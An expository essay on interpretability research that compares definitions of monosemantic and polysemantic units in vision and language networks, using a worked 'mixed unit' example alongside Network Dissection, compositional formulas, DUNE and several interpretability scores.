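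The subunits also seem useful for changing what a model does. In one test, a captioning model described photographs while the experimenters suppressed the subunits that supported a target concept, such as cake. One setting removed the target from 54% of captions and kept 67% of the other objects. When they suppressed the original units instead, the best setting that removed a similar share (55%) kept only 41% of the other objects. A few of the sparse autoencoders came closer, with one removing 53% and keeping 60%. This is good evidence that the subunits separate some of the concepts the network uses, although the test involved strong interventions on many subunits at once.

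### Beyond the strongest activations

*DUNE* uses two measures that help to compare top activations with the full range. Its *C-Score* is the average similarity among the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly. *SIM@1* is based on the single concept that best describes a unit. It is the correlation between the unit's real activations on held-out images and the activations predicted from how strongly that concept is present. SigLIP2 is a transformer trained on captioned images, and ConvNeXtV2 is the only convolutional network in the comparison. All values are percentages.

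| Network and measure | Original units | DUNE | Matryoshka autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, C-Score | 36.2 | 64.9 | 52.1 |
| DINOv2, SIM@1 | 10.5 | 34.1 | 30.2 |
| SigLIP2, C-Score | 35.0 | 68.0 | 44.2 |
| SigLIP2, SIM@1 | 12.4 | 24.0 | 13.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2, C-Score | 9.9 | 32.7 | 23.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2, SIM@1 | 18.2 | 18.5 | 27.5 |

For DINOv2, both methods improve the match across all images as well as among the top-activating ones. The mismatch is still large, since a correlation of 0.34 means one concept accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a typical subunit's activation. Some of the mismatch may come from the model that estimates how strongly each concept is present.

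The two measures give different results for the convolutional network, the most relevant case here. DUNE more than triples the similarity of the strongest images, but the best single concept predicts the subunits' activations no better than it predicts those of the original units. The difference of 0.3 points is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The Matryoshka autoencoder scores higher than DUNE on SIM@1 despite its lower C-Score, perhaps because it sets weak activations to zero and DUNE doesn't.

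SIM@1 covers the full range of activations but reduces it to one number, so it can't show at which activation levels a match fails. *DUNE* varied the activation cut-off in language models. In one test, a model explains a unit from examples, and the explanation is then checked on whether it predicts when the unit is active on new text. A unit normally counts as active above 1% of its maximum, and at this cut-off some autoencoders did better than DUNE in a small Gemma model. At a cut-off of 25%, DUNE came first with a score of 85.5.

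This shows that the ranking of methods can depend on the activation threshold. It also fits the idea that DUNE's subunits still have many weak responses that their explanations don't cover. But the test selected units separately at each threshold, so it doesn't show whether one unit's label stays the same across thresholds. A similar test on vision networks would be valuable.

Such a test couldn't reuse the thresholds from Network Dissection unchanged. The autoencoders for DINOv2 have 6,144 units and allow about 20 to be active on each patch, so the average unit is active on only 0.3% of patches. Even the usual mask of the top 0.5% would include patches where the unit's activation is zero. Drawing the curve against activation value would avoid this, but the result would depend on the scale of the activations.

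A fairer comparison might set the threshold by what share of the concept's pixels the mask contains. For both the original unit and the new direction, one could lower the threshold until the mask contains 25%, 50% and 75% of the horse pixels, and record what share of the mask lies on horses at each level. A direction with fewer secondary responses would keep a higher share as the threshold drops. A sparse unit that is zero on most horses would never reach 75%, which would show that its clean response covers only part of the concept.

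## Can a unit that responds to several concepts be called interpretable?

Researchers disagree about this partly because they define "interpretable" differently. Some require a unit to respond to only one concept, while others accept any label that fits better than the alternatives. Other possible criteria are that the unit can be described accurately, that people can predict its responses, or that it has a single role in the network's computation.

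The mixed unit from the earlier worked example gives values from 6 to 10 on concept A, from 3 to 7 on concept B, and from 0 to 2 everywhere else. A and B each cover 2% of the positions.

### One concept and nothing else

Losch and colleagues want each channel to represent a single semantic concept. They argue that people can't easily interpret a layer that spreads its information over hundreds of channels, and that inspection would be valuable in self-driving cars, for example. Their supervised bottleneck shows that a network can meet this requirement with little loss in segmentation score. With 70 channels in the middle of a street-scene network, each trained on a named material or part, the score fell only from 77.6 to 77.4. At a later point in the network, where the 70 channels replaced 4,096, it fell to 74.7.

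Their argument only partly supports the demand, because spreading one concept over many units is a different problem from mixing many concepts in one unit. Each unit in a layer could respond to a single concept while that concept is still spread over many units.

*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024), which is about language models, defines a neuron as monosemantic if only inputs that share a specific concept activate it. Taken literally, this definition rules out even the clean unit from the worked example, which has small positive activations on almost every input. The definition also assumes that each input belongs to exactly one concept, but a pixel in Broden can be labeled "cat", "leg" and "black" at once.

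A graded measure avoids the all-or-nothing verdict. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) divides a neuron's response to its strongest feature by the sum of its responses to all features:

$$r=\frac{\max_j h(F_j)}{\sum_j \max(0,\,h(F_j))}$$

Here $h(F_j)$ is the neuron's activation when only feature *j* is present. The published version adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The paper calls a neuron monosemantic if *r* exceeds 0.999, a cut-off it describes as arbitrary. The exact cut-off matters less in its toy models, where a distinct group of neurons scores almost exactly 1.

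Vision units have background activation, which can give the clean and mixed units nearly the same *r*. With a list of 100 concepts, the clean unit averages 8 on A and 1 on each of the others, so its *r* is 8/107, or 0.07. The mixed unit also gets 0.07. If we first subtract the background of 1, the clean unit scores 1 and the mixed unit 7/11, or 0.64. So the measure works only after someone has decided how much weak activation to ignore, which is much the same decision as choosing an activation threshold.

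The requirement of "one concept only" arguably excludes units that people understand perfectly well, such as a unit known to respond to cats and cars and to nothing else. One reason to exclude such a unit is that we can't tell from a high activation value which of the two is present. For the mixed unit, this is true only of values between 6 and 7, which are equally likely to come from A or B. Values above 7 always come from A, and values between 3 and 6 always come from B. Only 100 of the 400 positions that show A or B are ambiguous, so ambiguity is a weak reason to call this unit uninterpretable.

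### The best match is good enough

Network Dissection requires much less. At the usual top 0.5% of positions, the mixed unit scores 0.25 for "A" and 0 for "B", so it easily counts as a detector of A. The case for this practice is that an incomplete label can still be useful. Someone who wants to find where a network handles snow needs a unit that responds to snow more than to anything else, and may not care that it also responds weakly to dogs.

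Freiesleben (2023) argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that such labels don't show that units represent concepts. For a unit to represent a concept, he says, it must activate on instances of the concept, and removing or changing the unit must alter the concept's role in the network's predictions.

He finds the evidence weak on both counts. Bau and colleagues give no reason for the 0.04 cut-off, and even the best units they show reach an IoU of only about 0.3. In their ResNet, up to 37 units count as airplane detectors, while roughly three quarters of the concepts in the dataset match no unit at all. On function, he cites ablation results in which performance on a class fell by only about 8% on average, though it fell by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably have little effect on how well the network detects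 airplanes.

His complaint about the cut-off is fair, but the low scores matter less than he suggests. Even the clean unit scores only 0.25 at the top 0.5% of positions, because of the ceiling on IoU explained earlier.

The inference about the 37 units is also doubtful. Removing one unit may do little harm if others carry similar information. When Bau and colleagues removed a class's 20 most important units together, accuracy on that class fell almost to chance. However, they chose those units by importance, whereas Freiesleben's conditions call for removing every unit labelled "airplane" and checking whether the network can still use the concept.

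Freiesleben also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who changed the training objective to encourage units to specialise in a class or discourage them from doing so. Discouraging specialisation could improve performance, and enforcing it made performance worse. If networks don't need specialised units to work well, we have less reason to expect that a unit's best label will describe it fully.

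Neither of his conditions requires a unit to respond to only one concept. The mixed unit could represent both A and B in his sense if removing it affected the network's use of both. So his criticism is compatible with calling a polysemantic unit interpretable, as long as someone tests what the unit does.

### A short description, even "A or B"

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas describe units with logical formulas, such as "water OR river". They study the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using 1,105 concepts and the usual mask of the top 0.5% of activations.

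The search first scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then joins each of these to every other concept, using OR, AND or AND NOT, and again keeps the ten best results. Each later round adds one more concept. This *beam search* avoids testing every possible formula. There would be about 12 billion to test even with three concepts per formula.

Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raises this to 0.12, and one of ten concepts to 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, and excludes football fields. The unit apparently responds to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the closest single word.

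The average IoU across all units rises from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and formulas with more than ten add little. Longer formulas can also raise IoU artificially. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand to see whether the formulas made sense.

| What the unit seems to respond to | Units | Example of a formula or theme |
|---|---|---|
| One idea, named by related words | 50 | towers |
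| One visual pattern, named by unrelated words | 28 | "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", for vertical rails |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | |

The last row is the 31% mentioned earlier. The second row matters just as much for polysemanticity. Judged by the words alone, 68 of the 128 units seem to mix unrelated things, but for 28 of them, people who looked at the images saw a single pattern that the dataset has no label for. A sceptic could say that people read patterns such as "vertical rails" into the images afterwards. Showing that unit images of fences and prison bars would test this.

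The formulas also seem to help people anticipate what a network will do. Mu and Andreas used them to paste content into images in ways that changed the network's predictions as expected. The better a vision unit's formula fits, the more accurate the network tends to be when that unit is active (correlation 0.31).

But in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the same correlation was −0.60. The units with the best-fitting formulas in that model tended to detect shortcuts, such as a particular word that often goes with one answer, so a unit can be easy to describe without doing anything sensible.

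#### Finding the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because the first part of a good combination may not score well enough to stay in the top ten. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula.

Their method separates pixels with exactly one label from pixels with several. For pixels with one label, it can calculate the effect of joining two concepts exactly. If the unit is active on 30 single-label pixels of "cat" and 20 of "car", "cat OR car" matches 50 of them. On pixels with several labels, the two concepts may overlap, so the method calculates the smallest and largest possible match. It uses these results to set an upper limit on the IoU of a formula and anything built from it. The search can skip a family of formulas when their limit is below the best score found so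 far.

When concepts overlap, 10 to 40% of the formulas found by earlier beam searches are not the best ones. A formula could therefore change between two thresholds just because the search missed a better one at one of them. But the guarantee of finding the best formula applies only to a particular list of concepts, set of images, range of activation and set of allowed ways to combine concepts. The best formula under these conditions can still describe the unit poorly.

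#### The mixed unit's description

At the top 0.5% of positions, the mixed unit's mask contains only A, so even a perfect search would return "A" and miss the second response. "A or B" fits better only at looser thresholds.

A description that includes response strengths, such as Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums of concepts, would avoid having to choose between "A" and "A or B". Over all positions, "A" accounts for 58% of the variation in the mixed unit's activation, "A or B" for 71%, and "about 8 on A, 5 on B and 1 elsewhere" for 77%. The rest is random spread within the three groups, so no description in terms of A and B could do better.

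But one can describe almost any unit with enough terms, so this position needs a limit on the length of the description. A reasonable rule would be to add a concept only if it clearly improves the fit on images not used in the search. The mixed unit needs just two concepts, so it would pass easily.

### People can predict what the unit will do

One could call a unit interpretable if people can predict its behaviour, even if they can't put it into words. The human test described earlier measures this by having people choose which of two images fits a set of examples that strongly activate the unit. The Machine Interpretability Score, which Zimmermann and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the person with DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people.

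Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating examples and $E^-$ the weakly activating ones, and let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the two test images. If $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity between an image and a set of examples, the probability of a correct choice is

$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of test images. The constant α sets how confident the choices are. Its published value is 0.16, which in this formula couldn't produce a score above about 0.65, so the code presumably divides by it.

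The score correlates at 0.80 with human results for individual units, close to the limit of roughly 0.82 set by noise in the human data. Zimmermann and colleagues used the score to pick the easiest and hardest units in two networks, then tested 236 people on them. People did better than usual on the "easy" units and worse on the "hard" ones, which strongly supports the score. The researchers also scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that networks with better classification performance tend to have less interpretable units.

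An important limitation of the score is that both the examples and the test images come from the extremes of a unit's activations. Suppose someone has learned from the examples that the mixed unit responds to A. If the strongly activating test images come from the top 0.5%, they all show A, and this person always chooses correctly. If they come from the top 4%, half of them show B, so the person has to guess half of the time and accuracy drops to 75%. As reported earlier, people's accuracy did fall when the test images were less extreme.

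A fairer test would cover the whole range of activation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes one for units in sparse autoencoders. One model describes what a unit responds to, and another uses the description to rank new inputs with low, medium and high activations. The score is how much the ranking improves on an uninformed guess.

The description "A" would do fairly badly on this test for the mixed unit, because it gives no reason to rank B above everything other than A. The description "A strongly, B weakly" would do very well, so the unit would be predictable even though it responds to two concepts. Passing such a test is therefore at best evidence, not proof, that a unit is monosemantic.

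#### A score with four parts

In the master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) argues that no single measure is enough. The thesis's InterpScore is the simple average of four values between 0 and 1.

| Part | What it measures | Images used |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | how clearly the unit's activations separate the concept from everything else | the concept and others |
| Causal impact | how far the network's output moves when the unit's activation drops to zero or doubles | the concept only |
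| Robustness | how little the activation changes when the images contain noise or other distortions | the concept only |
| Human consistency | how often people recognise the concept in strongly activating images | the concept, plus synthesised images |

Bocini tested ten highly selective neurons from a 2,560-channel layer in a version of CLIP. Selectivity was almost exactly 1 for all ten (standard deviation 0.0002), so it couldn't distinguish between them. The combined score varied more (standard deviation 0.07).

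The average of the three parts that don't involve people also predicted human recognition better than selectivity did, explaining about 20 percentage points more of the variance. But selectivity hardly varied, which limited how much it could predict. The sample was also only ten neurons, so small that an unrelated variable would explain at least 20% of the variance about one time in five.

If we treat each position as an image, the mixed unit and the clean unit both have a selectivity of 1.00 for A. Even if half of the comparison images showed B, the mixed unit would still score 0.98. Selectivity saturates because it measures only whether A ranks above everything else, and the mixed unit ranks A above B nearly all the time.

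The other three parts can't make up for this, because none of them uses natural images of a second concept. A unit with an obvious secondary response could therefore get a high InterpScore. Adding images from lower activation ranges would be a simple improvement.

### A single role in the computation

The four positions so far judge a unit mainly by the images that activate it. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that this is the wrong place to look for a definition. It finds five criteria for monosemanticity in current research:

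- the unit activates on a coherent set of inputs
- it reliably detects a particular concept
- its behaviour has a short description in ordinary language
- it plays a single causal role in the computation
- it can't be split into smaller components

A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The paper argues that only two of them define monosemanticity. The first is that the unit corresponds to a single variable that makes a causal difference in the model's computation. The second is that splitting the unit further does not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The paper argues that some of the other criteria are inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity, and that the rest describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand.

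An example in the Alignment Forum post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* supports this separation. A unit might count how often the network has repeated some internal step. It would have exactly one role, and so be monosemantic under the two criteria, but it would be very hard to interpret from the inputs that activate it, which would probably show no visible pattern. The mixed unit may have two roles and still be easy to interpret.

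Whether the mixed unit has one role or two depends on how later layers use it. If the next filter ignores weak activations, the unit signals only A. If the next step is averaging, which keeps weak activations, the unit has two roles, provided the network uses it to recognise both A and B.

A third possibility is that later layers treat the response to B as if it were A. A LessWrong discussion, *misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part i*, considers a similar case, a neuron for horses that also fires for a cow at night. It suggests that the activation is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions. If the observer confidently expects a horse, the neuron means "horse" and has fired in error. If the observer expects brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, the neuron means "horse or cow at night". By this reasoning, an activation of 6.5 in the mixed unit should lead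 the network to treat A and B as about equally likely. If the activation points only to A, the response to B is interference.

#### Is a causal role too much to ask?

A causal role is hard to establish in practice. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), on how language models explain their own decisions, warns that information can be present in a model, and changing it can affect the output, without the model using that information. For instance, a component might matter only because it helps produce fluent text in general. The causal part of InterpScore has this weakness because it measures how much the output changes but not whether the change is related to the concept. The single-unit experiment outlined earlier avoids this by recording the effects on each concept separately.

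Some researchers would also ask why causal roles matter if a label is useful in practice. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses the wholly pragmatic view, which judges interpretability by success on test tasks, and replies that such success is informative only if the method has found something that also holds beyond the task. This seems right for the mixed unit. The label "A" would work on images without any B, but it would mislead anyone who relied on it once B appeared.

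A third worry is that the "chosen level of detail" brings human judgement back in. A unit that responds to horses and dogs might have one role in a network trained only to recognise animals, but two in a network trained to tell the species apart. Even within one network, splitting the unit's role in two may not help a researcher explain a prediction of "animal", though it will help explain a prediction of "horse".

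### Five verdicts on one unit

The table applies each position to the mixed unit.

| Requirement | Verdict on the mixed unit | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One concept only | fails | passes if only activations above 7 count |
| Best match | passes as "A" | a common enough B would win at loose thresholds |
| Short, accurate description | passes as "A strongly, B weakly" | "A" alone leaves out much of the behaviour |
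| People can predict it | passes on extreme images | on weaker ones, people have to know about B |
| Single causal role | undecided | how later layers use the response to B |

The positions agree about the clean unit, provided that later layers use it for A. They disagree about the mixed unit because it also responds weakly to B. A description of the mixed unit that includes B satisfies the third and fourth requirements across the full range of activation. Two concepts and their strengths explain everything about the unit except noise, so it seems reasonable to call it interpretable. That doesn't make it monosemantic or justify labeling it only "A".

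Even the word "polysemantic" may not fit the mixed unit under a recent definition. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a neuron polysemantic if its activations on two distinct concepts are both large and changing these activations affects the model's behaviour for both. Their example of a monosemantic neuron stays close to zero whenever its concept is absent. The mixed unit averages 5 on B, which isn't close to zero but may not be large either, so the unit could be neither monosemantic nor polysemantic, depending on the threshold for "large".

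### When the concepts are related

The verdicts above don't depend on what A and B stand for, but it matters whether they are horses and dogs or horses and cars. A unit that responds to horses and dogs may be responding to a single broader concept, such as "animal". As the earlier check on categories showed, it would then have to respond to other animals too. If it responds to no other animal, it still responds to two concepts, though they are related.

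A unit that responds to related concepts is also easier to describe and predict. The label "sports fields" replaces a formula of ten terms, and someone who has seen nine pictures of horses that activate a unit is more likely to guess that a dog activates it than that a car does. The Machine Interpretability Score should also be higher for such units, since it depends on how similar the images look.

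On the causal position, human judgments of similarity aren't decisive, because two things that seem unrelated to us could be the same variable for the network, as with the Komondor and the mop. Barez and colleagues allow for this by defining a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. This definition doesn't require people to have a word for the concept, so a unit that seems to mix unrelated concepts may respond to a single unnamed one.

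Freiesleben uses a narrower notion of a *human* concept, which at least one person must be able to use and communicate. He speculates that most useful concepts are ones people don't use. On his account, a network could learn such a concept, but a unit that represented it would not represent a human concept.

The broader definition is sensible, but if a concept doesn't need a name, one could claim that any odd collection of images shares a concept, and no unit would ever count as polysemantic. Such a claim should therefore be testable. If cats and car fronts share an unnamed property for unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, researchers should be able to find or construct images that have the property but show neither cats nor cars, and these images should activate the unit. The network should also use the unit in the same way for cats and car fronts.

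A unit can also be monosemantic without being interpretable if the one concept it responds to has no name. If people can learn to recognise the concept from examples, the unit is interpretable in the sense of the prediction test, even without a label. If they can't, the unit is still monosemantic but, for now, not interpretable.

### What threshold stability is evidence for

Threshold stability means something different under each position. If an interpretable unit must respond to only one concept, a second curve that rises as the threshold loosens is evidence that the unit is not interpretable, once the checks for context, coarse maps and concept size have ruled out other causes. A lack of change is much weaker evidence that the unit is interpretable. The mixed unit keeps the label "A" over 88% of the range in the earlier example, and a unit that responds equally to A and B has an even flatter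 curve than the clean unit.

If the best match is good enough, testing stability mainly shows whether the label depends on an arbitrary threshold. A label that holds at both 0.25% and 1% is more trustworthy than one that holds only at 0.5%. A change in the label at 4% would matter less to someone who uses it only for strong activations.

If the goal is an accurate description, a change in the best formula isn't necessarily a defect. When the mixed unit's formula goes from "A" to "A or B" as the threshold drops, the change reveals the weaker response to B, which belongs in the description. The fuller description, "A strongly, B weakly", should remain stable because it predicts how the mask will change with the threshold. One can test it by using it to predict the curves for "A" and "B" and comparing them with the measured curves.

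Under the prediction view, threshold stability might indicate how far people can generalise from a unit's strongest images to its weaker activations. This is plausible, but no study has measured both stability and generalisation on the same units.

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that more stable units in sparse autoencoders are more monosemantic, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder. This correlation shouldn't count as evidence about activation thresholds, because "stability" has several meanings in this field, including a label's persistence when the images change.

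Threshold stability is least informative about a unit's causal role. Later layers don't apply Network Dissection's thresholds, and the activations that affect them could lie anywhere in the unit's range. If the next filter doesn't respond to anything below 7, the mixed unit's label can change at a threshold of 4 even though activations near 4 have no effect on that filter. A unit could also keep the label "snow" at every threshold tested while later layers use it to detect something that usually occurs with snow. A score curve can show which ranges of activation are worth testing for causal effects. For the mixed unit, that range would be 3 to 6, where every activation comes from B.
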